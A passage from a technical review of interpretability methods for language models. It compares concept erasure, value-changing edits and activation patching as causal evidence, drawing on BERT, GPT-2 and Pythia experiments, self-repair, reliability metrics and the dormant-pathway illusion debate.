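Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked, less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because removing a head often shrinks the hidden state, while reversing a signal doesn't have to. The results cover little beyond true-false judgments, so they don't show that all self-repair works this way.

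Opposition also occurs in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reversed the output of the layer just before them. The correction was stronger when the earlier layer's output was stronger. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that opposition and backup can occur together. As the researchers removed ten heads from a Pythia model one at a time, backup heads contributed more, while other heads' suppression of the answer nearly disappeared.

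A null result from an erasure experiment means different things under opposition and backup. If the opposition a concept triggers nearly cancels its support for an answer, the concept has little net effect, but the model still uses it. If a backup takes over when the concept is erased, the concept may contribute a lot in normal use even though erasing it changes nothing.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to expose a backup component. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which it had to choose between two names, then removed three attention heads that help produce the correct name. The correct name's lead in score fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as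 much damage as the combined damage from removing each separately. The researchers also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main component is removed.

After erasing a concept, an experimenter could similarly fix the outputs of only those components suspected of compensating. Holding every later component at its normal output would also undo the damage that erasure does through them.

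Self-repair is usually incomplete, so it explains a weak effect better than no effect. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether it also occurs for individual features. Erasure may be harder to compensate for than the loss of one attention head, because it removes what every earlier component has written about the concept at the edited position.

### Edits that come too late and measures that miss the effect

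BERT has already used the subject's number by layer 9, so erasing it from the noun there no longer affects the verb. If Lasri and colleagues had erased it only at that layer, they might have concluded that BERT did not use the noun's number. Repeating the edit at other layers and tokens guards against this error.

A coarse measure can hide an effect even when the edit is in the right place. An average over all words can hide a large loss on a rare kind of word, or losses on some words if gains on others offset them. The sample may also be too small. With 1,000 test words and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point loss would be hard to detect without comparing the same words before and after the edit.

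### Does BERT use phrase boundaries?

These distinctions help interpret the null result for phrase boundaries. Erasing the boundaries from BERT's last layer slightly raised accuracy on visible words. No layers came after it that could have rebuilt the boundaries or compensated for their loss. A nonlinear trace may have remained, but the output step, which Elazar and colleagues describe as multiplication by the matrix of word vectors, could have made only limited use of it.

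They favor the explanation that BERT processes phrase boundaries earlier, but this remains unsettled. When they erased boundary information from one layer at a time with the words masked, the effect was largest at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. This fits the idea that the boundaries matter mostly in the middle layers. But the effect for phrase starts was small, and the words were visible in the experiment where erasure changed nothing.

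The task may also have been too easy to reveal an effect, since BERT can reproduce a visible word without knowing where the phrase begins. With visible words, KL divergence was no more sensitive than accuracy, at 0.01 for both the targeted and the random edits. With masked words, it was 0.06 for phrase starts and 0.13 for phrase ends, about three times the values for random edits (0.02 and 0.04). This adds to the evidence from the small accuracy losses that the last layer makes some use of phrase boundaries when predicting masked words.

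The null result supports only the conclusion that BERT does not need linear information about phrase boundaries in its last layer to reproduce a word it can see. Masking the words and erasing boundary information from every layer, alongside a control matched for variance, would better test whether BERT uses that information at all.

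## Is it more informative to change a concept's value than to erase it?

Changing a concept's value can be more informative than erasing it, because we can predict the specific new answer a change should produce, rather than just worse performance. If turning singular into plural makes a model switch from "is" to "are", general damage is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear that changing a value is also more reliable than erasing it. The evidence for that came from BERT, mostly did not hold for linear edits in other models, and relied on a measure that seems to favor changes. Erasure is sometimes the only option, because some concepts have no obvious alternative value.

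### Testing the edit before the model

Canby and colleagues argue that researchers should check what an edit did to the hidden states before interpreting the model's behavior. They ask whether the edit fully removed or changed the target concept (completeness) and whether it left other concepts alone (selectivity). To measure both, they train validation probes on unedited hidden states, using different sentences from those used to fit the edit, and then run the probes on the edited states.

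The scores compare lists of probabilities. The distance d between two lists is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If p is the validation probe's prediction for the target concept after the edit, and the concept has k possible values, then

completeness of a change = 1 − d(p, all probability on the new value)

completeness of an erasure = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) d(p, equal probability on every value).

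The factor k/(k − 1) makes the lowest possible score 0. If q and q′ are the predictions for some other concept before and after the edit, then

selectivity = 1 − d(q, q′)/m,

where m is the largest distance from q that any prediction could have. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to 0.

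Suppose the probe gives a singular noun a 98% probability of being singular. If an edit meant to make the noun plural raises the probability of plural to 90%, its completeness is 0.90. If an eraser leaves the probability of singular at 80%, the distance from an even split is 0.3, so its completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.40. If the eraser also lowers the probability that a neighboring noun is plural from 90% to 70%, the distance between the two predictions is 0.2 and the largest possible distance, m, is 0.9, so its selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. The eraser's reliability, the harmonic mean of its completeness and selectivity, is 0.53.

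### Why erasure looked worse in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested these edits on verb agreement, using Wikipedia sentences. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the target concept is the grammatical number of "boy", and an edit is selective to the extent that it preserves the number of "keys". They fit the edits on 40% of the sentences, trained the validation probes on another 40% and tested on the remaining 20%. In the last layer, the validation probes identified whether the two nouns were singular or plural with 97.3% and 94.4% accuracy.

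Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of directions INLP removes. This table gives the scores in BERT's last layer at each method's most reliable setting, from the February 2025 version of the paper:

| Edit | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
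| AlterRep | Changes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

RLACE, another linear eraser, finds its directions by training an eraser and a probe against each other. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers, but instead of projecting the directions out, it pushes the hidden state to the side that the classifiers label as the new value. FGSM is nonlinear. It uses a small neural network as its probe and moves each number in the hidden state by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the probe's score for the new value.

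The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most direct, because both use the same kind of classifier. INLP was slightly more selective, so its lower reliability comes entirely from lower completeness. Canby and colleagues concluded that erasure was far less reliable than changing a value and might not be an effective way to find out what a model uses.

### What changed in the published version

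The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 no longer draws that conclusion. It gives these reliability scores for the last layers of five models:

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (erases) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (changes) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
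| FGSM (changes) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |

The best linear eraser beats AlterRep, the linear method for changing values, in four of the five models. The exception is BERT, whose scores are the same as before. INLP beats AlterRep in all three Pythia models, by a wide margin in the two larger ones. In GPT-2, INLP does worse than AlterRep, but RLACE does better.

The published version instead emphasizes the difference between linear and nonlinear edits. The February version found nonlinear edits more reliable in early and middle layers and linear edits more reliable in later ones. The published version concludes that nonlinear edits are more reliable in almost every case, except for AlterRep in BERT's last three layers. The methods ranked much the same when the validation probes were linear, so the advantage of nonlinear edits does not come just from testing with nonlinear probes.

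However, every nonlinear edit in the study changes the concept's value instead of erasing it, so the high scores of these edits could come from being nonlinear, from changing the value, or from both. Separating these explanations would require a nonlinear eraser, which the study did not include.

The advantage of nonlinear edits is also less consistent than these scores suggest. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing a value, using the same measures and the same source of sentences. In Llama-3 8B, FGSM's reliability was 0.42, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. In Pythia 70M, FGSM scored higher, at 0.61 to AlterRep's 0.49. Different models and settings may explain the contrast with the earlier results, but a ranking that changes this much is weak support for a general rule about which kind of edit to use.

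Their own method scored highest, at 0.87 and 0.89. It uses no probe, and at the last layer it moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of the new verb form relative to the old one. This controls the verb well but is a poor test of whether the model uses number, because the edit would favor the new verb even if the model normally chose verbs without any encoding of number. High completeness and selectivity therefore don't guarantee that an edit is suitable for testing a causal claim.

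### Does the measure favor changes?

Erasing a concept completely is harder than changing its value. A change scores well on completeness if it pushes the hidden state far enough past the boundary between singular and plural, and overshooting doesn't lower its score. To score well, an eraser has to move the state exactly to where the validation probe gives singular and plural equal probability.

Suppose x is a noun's component along the number direction, typically −1 for singular nouns and +1 for plural ones, and the probe's probability of plural is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). An eraser that sets x to 0 for every noun has a completeness of 1. An eraser that sets x to 0.3 for every noun also removes all information about number from x, but its completeness is only 0.46 because the probe gives every noun a 77% probability of being plural. If an edit is meant to make nouns plural by setting x to 1, but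 misses by the same amount and sets it to 0.7, its completeness is 0.94.

INLP's completeness of 0.33 in BERT means the probe still gave an average probability of about 83% to whichever number it favored, singular or plural. The score doesn't measure whether the favored number was the noun's original one. If the probe had classified nearly every erased state as singular, the score would have been low even though the probe's predictions no longer depended on the original number.

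The imbalance between singular and plural subjects could lower the score further. About 70% of the subjects were singular, and the data for the validation probes kept this proportion. If a probe's output for a perfectly erased state matched that proportion, the eraser's completeness would be only 0.60. With a selectivity of 0.78, its reliability would be 0.68, still below AlterRep's 0.83, so the imbalance alone cannot account for the whole gap.

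Canby and colleagues never train validation probes on edited states because the language model has no chance to adapt to those states either. They use an even split as the target because a state that encodes nothing about number should not favor either value.

The first argument is a good reason not to rely only on newly trained probes. But a frozen probe may react differently from the frozen model to states that neither has seen before. This risk matters more for erasure, because an erased state may lie in a region with no natural examples, while a changed state can land among natural examples of the new value.

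A fairer measure would keep the probe frozen but compare its average predictions for originally singular and originally plural nouns. If the eraser works, the two averages should be equal, whether they are 50% or 77%. Reporting the accuracy of a newly trained probe would also help, because the averages could be equal even if information remains that the frozen probe doesn't use.

Canby and colleagues also found that more complete edits had a larger effect on verb choice, which they take as support for their measure. Part of this pattern is expected when comparing erasing a concept with changing its value. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.62% of the time. A perfect change would make it choose the wrong verb almost every time, whereas a perfect erasure would only reduce its accuracy to chance. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore can't show which edit was more successful.

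### Deleting, adding and replacing

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, studied the two parts of a concept change separately. They gave five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. In one prompt, the models had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model should first infer "black hole". Each prompt was paired with another that had the same kind of question about a different concept.

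To get a vector for a concept, the researchers told the model to remember it and then had it read an unrelated sentence about Paris. They subtracted the usual background at each position from the hidden states for that sentence, then averaged the results. They then edited the model's hidden states on the original prompt by deleting the original concept, adding the partner's concept, or doing both. They ran 2,400 trials of each edit on each model.

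This table shows results averaged over the five models, for the version of the method based on a technique called J-lens. A clean swap means the partner's answer was among the model's ten most probable next tokens and the original answer was not.

| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only | 4.5% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| Add only | 40.3% | 32.1% | 28.1% |
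| Delete and add | 46.0% | 16.2% | 39.8% |
| Add a random direction | 3.4% | 93.9% | 1.3% |

Deletion usually removed the original answer but rarely produced the partner's, as expected if the model needed the original concept and had nothing to replace it with. Counting only the cases where the partner's answer replaced the original would have missed this effect. Addition produced the partner's answer much more often. It also displaced the original answer about as often as deletion did, even though the original concept was still present. Losing the original answer after an addition therefore does not show that the model needed the original concept.

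Combining deletion with addition produced the highest rate of clean swaps in every model, from 15.7% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59.0% in Llama-3.3 70B. Addition alone produced 6.8% and 54.9% in those two models, so deletion made a much larger difference in some models than in others.

The random control suits addition better than deletion. Gong and colleagues added random directions of matched size but did not report the effect of deleting an unrelated concept, so some of the answers lost after deletion could reflect general damage. Addition has a different weakness, because adding the "black hole" vector might directly favor associated words such as "event horizon" without supplying the step the model normally uses to reach that answer.

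These results suggest that deletion tests whether the model can still give its usual answer without the original concept, while addition tests whether a new concept can lead it to a predicted answer. Replacing the original concept with the new one gives the clearest change in behavior, but running only the full replacement wouldn't show how much the deletion and the addition each contributed.

### When there is no value to change to

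Changing a concept's value requires a suitable alternative value, and many concepts don't have one. Grammatical number in English has two values, so the alternative to singular is plural. With 45 part-of-speech tags, each word has 44 alternatives, and many of them make little sense. It is hard to predict what BERT should do if the hidden state for "the" is changed to encode a past-tense verb. Canby and colleagues' completeness score can average over all the alternatives, but the model's behavior for each one is still hard to predict.

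Erasure is more natural for testing whether a model needs a concept at all, such as whether it needs part of speech to predict words. It may also be the only practical choice when a concept, such as the topic of a review, has no opposite. A researcher could change the topic from films to restaurants, but the result would depend on choosing restaurants as well as on removing films.

When a concept does have clear alternatives, a single method can provide both edits. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest gives each class its own reversible function, f_i, which maps that class's hidden states onto a distribution shared by all classes. Applying the function erases the concept. Applying it and then reversing another class's function changes the concept:

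erased state = f_i(h)

changed state = f_j⁻¹(f_i(h)),

where i is the original class and j is the new one.

Suppose that along one direction, singular nouns are centered on −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and plural nouns on +3 with a standard deviation of 2. Each class's function subtracts that class's center and divides by its standard deviation. A singular noun at −2 is one standard deviation above its center, so its erased value is 1. Reversing the plural function gives 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, one standard deviation above the plural center. A plural noun at 5 would also have an erased value of 1. AlterRep with α = 1 would instead move the singular noun to +2, without accounting for how widely plural nouns vary.

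Both edits come from the same functions, so a difference in their effects could not come from locating the concept in different places. But the changed state is better suited to testing a frozen model, because it should resemble natural states of the new class. MUtE constructs the erased state by repeatedly rotating the hidden state and reshaping each coordinate toward a standard normal distribution. This puts the erased state in a different coordinate system from the one the model's later layers were trained on, so feeding it to them directly would be a poor test of what they use.

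MUtE also needs discrete classes and a classifier that predicts which class each hidden state belongs to. If the classifier labels a singular noun as plural, the edit applies the wrong function. This error is more likely for concepts whose classes overlap than for concepts like grammatical number, which probes can classify almost perfectly.

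## How does erasure compare with activation patching as causal evidence?

Erasure and activation patching support different causal claims. Erasing a concept from a layer tests whether the model needs the concept's encoding there. Patching copies activations from one run into another, and can test whether a component is needed for a behavior or is enough to produce it. The results can differ even if both experiments are sound, often because the model stores the same information in several places. In studies that ran both tests, supplying a concept often produced the expected answer even though removing it did little harm.

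### Patching in two directions

The prompts "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ in one word. A model should prefer "are" after the first and "is" after the second. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behavior they want to explain "clean" and the other "corrupted". Here, the plural prompt is the clean one.

To patch a component, such as an attention head, they run the model on one prompt and save the component's output. They then run the model on the other prompt, overwrite the component's output with the saved values, and let the later layers compute from there. What this tests depends on the direction of the copying:

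- **Clean into corrupted:** The model reads "key", but one component has the values it had for "keys". If the model now prefers "are", that component was sufficient to restore the clean behavior.
- **Corrupted into clean:** The model reads "keys", but one component has the values it had for "key". If the model no longer prefers "are", that component was necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising. They use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how different the results can be. An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts are random words.

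Noising the head, the neuron or either word's vector destroys the answer, so all of them are necessary. Of the components, only the neuron restores the answer when denoised. Restoring the head's output recovers only "Nobel", and restoring the vector for "Peace" recovers only "Peace". The neuron is sufficient because the model computed its clean value from both words. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't show that the patched component computed the answer by itself, since the patched value also includes the results of earlier layers that fed into it.

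Path patching is a finer version that edits the connection between two components instead of a component's whole output. In the same circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. But to keep the clean run working while corrupting everything else, the experimenter must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean.

### What each method needs and what it changes

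Activation patching uses pairs of prompts that should differ only in the property of interest and whose tokens usually have to line up. Such pairs are easy to write for grammatical number ("key" and "keys") but hard for part of speech, because replacing a noun with a verb usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. A single pair is enough to run an experiment, although the result may not hold for other sentences. Erasure works with ordinary text, but fitting the eraser takes many labeled examples.

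The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt finds those that process the language. Patching misses components that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the model's answer depends on them. For instance, comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden could miss a component that detects political leaders.

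Erasure removes the differences among all of a concept's labeled values, while patching replaces one value with another. For example, patching an activation from a corrupted run into a clean run gives the model the wrong grammatical number for the subject, which can hurt its performance more than having no number at all. "Necessary" therefore means something slightly different in the two experiments.

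Patching and erasure also support different kinds of claims. Patching one attention head supports a claim about a component, such as that the head carries information distinguishing "keys" from "key". Erasing grammatical number from a layer supports a claim about a concept, that later layers rely on linear information about number at the edited tokens, whichever components put it there. Patching is the better choice for finding the responsible head, while an experimenter who wants to know whether the model uses number at all has more reason to use erasure.

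Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because it tends to keep hidden states closer to normal. The ablations they discuss replace a component's whole output with zeros or an average, whereas concept erasure removes only selected directions, so their advice does not establish whether patching is better than erasure. Grant and colleagues showed that patching can also create states the model never produces.

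Damage to the model can make a concept look necessary in an erasure experiment, or a component look partly sufficient in a denoising experiment. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1 after the corrupted prompt. A patch that merely disrupts the model might bring both to 0.5, which looks like halfway to the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately, as well as the difference between them.

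Patching also has a counterpart to the random-direction control, which is to insert states from an unrelated input. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) took runs in which a Qwen vision-language model had failed on a corrupted input and replaced the hidden states for the whole prompt. At the first block, states from the matching clean input repaired 95.96% of the failures, while states from an unrelated clean input repaired none. Replacing every state that early is almost the same as changing the prompt, so this result mainly confirms that the method works. At block 27, matching states repaired 3.03% and unrelated states 2.02%, so a patch, like an erasure, can come too late in the network to have much effect.

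### Why neither result implies the other

Suppose two components each write 1 into the hidden state after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. An OR model predicts "are" if the two values sum to more than 0.75, so one component is enough. An AND model predicts "are" only if the sum is above 1.75, so it needs both. Erasure here replaces a value with its average, 0.5. The table shows which verb each model predicts after four treatments.

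| Edit | OR model, plural subject | OR model, singular subject | AND model, plural subject | AND model, singular subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | are | is | are | is |
| One component patched from the other sentence | are | are | is | is |
| Number erased from one component | are | is | is | is |
| Number erased from the whole layer | are | are | is | is |

In the OR model, patching one component with its plural value is enough to produce "are" after a singular subject, but erasing number from that component changes nothing. In the AND model, the same patch changes nothing, but erasing number from the component makes the model predict "is" after plural subjects.

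Erasing number from the whole layer affects both models because it removes both copies at once. Each model then predicts the same verb after every subject, so accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced test. The experimenter still has to test both singular and plural subjects, since the OR model makes no errors on plural ones. Whole-layer erasure misses copies in nonlinear form and copies at any other tokens the experimenter leaves unedited.

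If a layer's hidden states are divided into a part S and everything else, copying the clean S into the corrupted run produces the same states as copying the corrupted version of everything else into the clean run. S is therefore sufficient exactly when the rest of the layer is not necessary for carrying the difference between the two prompts. To find out whether S itself is necessary, the experimenter has to run a different test, corrupting S and leaving the rest clean.

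### A theorem about patching and ablation

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved that the effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities. In the theorem, several carriers, such as attention heads, add to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Let α_i(x) be the strength of carrier i on input x, and let β_i be the carrier's weight in the score. Patching the carrier from input A into a run on input B changes B's score by

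β_i(α_i(A) − α_i(B)),

while deleting the carrier changes B's score by

−β_i α_i(B).

The effect of patching depends on how much the carrier differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deletion depends only on its value for B. Neither effect sets a limit on the other. If β is 1 and a carrier has a value of 5 on both inputs, patching leaves the score unchanged, but deletion changes it by 5.

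A simple example proves that patching can change an answer when deletion does not. Suppose two carriers each have a value of 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the sign of their sum determines the answer. A scores 2 and B scores −1, so their answers differ. Patching either carrier from A into B raises B's score to 0.5, which flips its answer. Deleting either carrier from B, by setting it to 0, raises the score only to −0.5, which does not. Either carrier is therefore enough to change B's answer, even though the original answer does not depend on either one alone.

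The theorem is about deleting a component's contribution, which sets the carrier to zero. An eraser that keeps the mean instead sets the carrier to its average, which is 0.25 for each carrier if A and B are equally common. Erasing one carrier then raises B's score by 0.75, half the effect of patching. This ratio always holds with two equally common values and a linear score. The two methods can still disagree about whether the answer flips, since erasure leaves B's score at −0.25. But a mean-preserving eraser cannot produce a large effect from a carrier that is the same on both inputs. Erasing both carriers gives A and B the same score, 0.5, as in the whole-layer case.

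Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to recall the value paired with a given key. A marker indicated whether the next token was the key itself or a code for another key. In one network, patching the output of a single feed-forward block between the two formats flipped 85% of answers. Removing from the block's weights the directions that distinguished the formats, which resembles mean projection on one component, still left 57% of answers correct in the format tested. These synthetic tasks show that the mismatch can occur in a trained network, but not how common it is in language models.

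### Patching one direction

Patching a whole component swaps everything in it that differs between the two runs. To swap a single concept, researchers can patch only a subspace, which may be as small as one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are the hidden states from the two runs, the patched state for B is

h_B′ = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v)v.

Erasing the direction v would remove h_B's component along it without replacing that component with h_A's. Because subspace patching can test the same directions as an eraser, it is the most direct way to compare the two methods.

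Researchers can choose v using labels, as for erasure, or search for a direction that has the desired effect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced the best-known search method, distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues used to find a sentiment direction. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb", and search for directions that can be swapped between sentences with the predicted effect.

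The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. A score of 1 for every variable means that all the tested interventions have the same effect in the model and in the hypothesis (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs.

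Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a subspace represents. In one experiment, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another. But the subspace could be split into parts that represented the identities of the two words, so the model might have been storing the words there instead of the relation between them.

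### The dormant-pathway illusion

A patch can also change the output in the predicted way through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen when a direction v combines two unrelated directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2.

The disconnected direction differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect later layers, while the dormant direction can change the output but has the same value for both prompts. Patching either one alone would therefore leave the output unchanged. Patching along a combination of the two can change it, because the prompts' difference in the disconnected direction makes the patch alter the dormant direction as well.

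Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B, and later layers read only the second number. Patching from A into B along the combined direction, (0.71, 0.71), adds (1, 1) to B's state, giving (0, 1). The second number is now 1 instead of 0, which may be enough to switch the answer to A's. But in normal runs the second number is the same for both prompts, so the model cannot be using it to tell them apart.

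An eraser fitted to labels would avoid this mistake. The average states for A and B differ only in the first number, so LEACE or mean projection would remove it and leave the output unchanged. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the model does not use that number. Erasing the combined direction would not expose the illusion, because it would turn A into (0.5, −0.5) and B into (−0.5, 0.5), which also changes the number that later layers use. The eraser fitted to labels avoids the mistake because its direction is chosen by what it encodes instead of by its effect on the output.

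Makelov and colleagues expect the problem mainly inside feed-forward blocks, where the internal vector has many directions that the block's final matrix ignores. They tested GPT-2 on the task Li and Janson used. In this task, a sentence names two people and repeats one name, and the model must supply the other. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one block that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that similar directions probably exist in every feed-forward block between two components that pass a feature along, and that the model is unlikely to use all of them.

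They also found a direction for the order of the names that the model did seem to use, and further experiments on how the model processed it supported this. They consider the illusion less likely when patching the hidden states passed between layers, which most erasure experiments also edit.

Makelov and colleagues' test splits a direction into the part that affects the next matrix's output and the part that doesn't. The direction counts as illusory if patching only the first part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally vary along some directions that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction will often have a part with no effect.

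To show that this test can reject a correct direction, Wu and colleagues use a network that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should be the correct direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the part of this direction that can affect the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output to just 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

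This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales each part to length 1, and say this would make the apparent illusion larger. But the output after rescaling is 5, so the correct direction passes the test. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov and colleagues would consider illusory, also passes. The network has only one output, so it is too simple to settle the dispute.

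Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experimental evidence is stronger. The suspicious directions in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0 to 4.2%, while GPT-2's accuracy on the original task was 91.6%. Makelov and colleagues instead measured the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which can be large even when the answer rarely flips. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure.

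The two sides agree that such a patch affects the model but disagree about how to interpret the effect. An effect through a dormant pathway is good evidence that a direction can control the output, but poor evidence that the model normally uses it. Amnesic probing is meant to test normal use, so the warning is justified for that purpose even if the original examples were weak. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in models, and alignment search often exploited them. This shows that the risk is real, although Liu and Chen found few signs of the problem in unmodified models.

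### Studies that ran both tests

Rozanova and colleagues compared erasure with its opposite on a task where they knew which concepts mattered. Models had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed only in a noun phrase. "She bought a dog" implies "She bought an animal", but "She didn't buy a dog" does not imply "She didn't buy an animal". The answer depends on how the two phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the inference, as negation does here.

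The erasure experiments applied INLP to the last hidden state before the classifier. In a version of RoBERTa with 79.79% accuracy, erasing the relation between the phrases raised accuracy by 0.06 points, erasing the type of context lowered it by 0.09, and erasing both raised it by 0.32. Even erasing the correct answer lowered it by only 1.57 points, although a probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78.05% to 40.56%. There were exceptions, such as another version of RoBERTa in which erasing the correct answer lowered accuracy by 16.53 points.

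This result is better evidence that the erasure was incomplete than that the model doesn't use information about the correct answer. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the hidden states were highly redundant and that INLP removed too few directions. They describe the classifier as linear, which creates a tension in their explanation, because a linear classifier that remained almost 80% accurate would itself prove that linear information about the answer had survived. Either INLP's probes missed some of that information, or the classifier had a nonlinear step that could use other traces.

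The next experiment used mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions INLP found and removes everything else. Adding directions for the correct answer, or for both concepts together, raised accuracy sharply, and faster than adding random directions did. Directions for the relation between the phrases had nearly as strong an effect. Directions for the type of context did not clearly outperform random ones, so the evidence that they were enough on their own is weak.

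Random directions were an unreliable control in this test. Keeping as few as three of them could restore the model's full accuracy or leave it far lower, depending on which three were kept. Accuracy also tends to rise as more directions are kept, whatever they encode. Mnestic probing therefore needs comparisons with many random sets of directions, and it has the same problem with correlated information as erasure.

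Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, used patching for both tests in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They showed it 50 national flags and asked for each country's capital. They compared these runs with runs on a plain gray image and kept only the cases in which the model was right with the flag and wrong without it. They then edited the part of the hidden states that lay along a set of directions linked to the country:

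1. To test necessity, they replaced this part in the flag run with its value from the gray run and checked whether the answer became wrong.
2. To test sufficiency, they copied this part from the flag run into the gray run and checked whether the answer became right.

With the largest set of directions, the copied components recovered about 85% of the answers, but they were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. So in about 70% of cases, the components were enough to produce the right capital, but the model could still name it without them. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also have supported the original answers.

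The recovery rate may be high partly because the model had already computed information about the capital in the flag run's later layers, and some of that information could lie along the country directions. This would be the same effect as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, where patching the neuron brings in the results of earlier steps. When Huang and Wang used directions for the capital itself, the components recovered nearly every answer and were necessary more often.

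Huang and Wang repeated the tests on nine models from three families. In every family, the country components were necessary less often in larger models. Sufficiency rose with size in the Gemma and DeepSeek models but fell in the Qwen models. If larger models store information more redundantly, removing one set of directions is a less sensitive test for them. But the tests used a fixed number of directions per concept, which may have captured less of the relevant information in larger models.

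Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that how well erasure works compared with patching can vary even between closely related concepts. They added or removed sparse-autoencoder features linked to relations between words. The features for "more general than", as in "dog" and "animal", were easy to add but hard to suppress, while those for "more specific than", as in "dog" and "beagle", were easy to add and to suppress. The effects were reliable only in the largest of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the effects with a probe instead of the model's own output, so the results concern how the model encodes the relations, not whether it uses them.

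### What the results allow researchers to claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful patch shows only that changing the patched part of the model changes its output, on average, for the tested prompts. Calling that part "the mechanism" behind the behavior would require evidence that the model needs it and that no other part could do the same job. Erasure supports a similarly limited claim about removing a concept at a given layer. Neither result automatically extends to other kinds of prompt.

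Joshi and colleagues set a higher standard for necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda, who call a component necessary if corrupting it breaks the behavior in the experiment. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which such an experiment cannot establish by itself. They still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step toward that standard.

The table below gives the most likely interpretation of each combination of erasure and patching results when both tests target the same concept at the same layer and tokens, on the same task. "Supplying" means patching in the concept's value from another run.

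| Does supplying the concept produce the expected answer? | Does erasing it hurt more than controls do? | Most likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses this encoding, and changing it is enough to change the answer | Both edits changed a correlated property |
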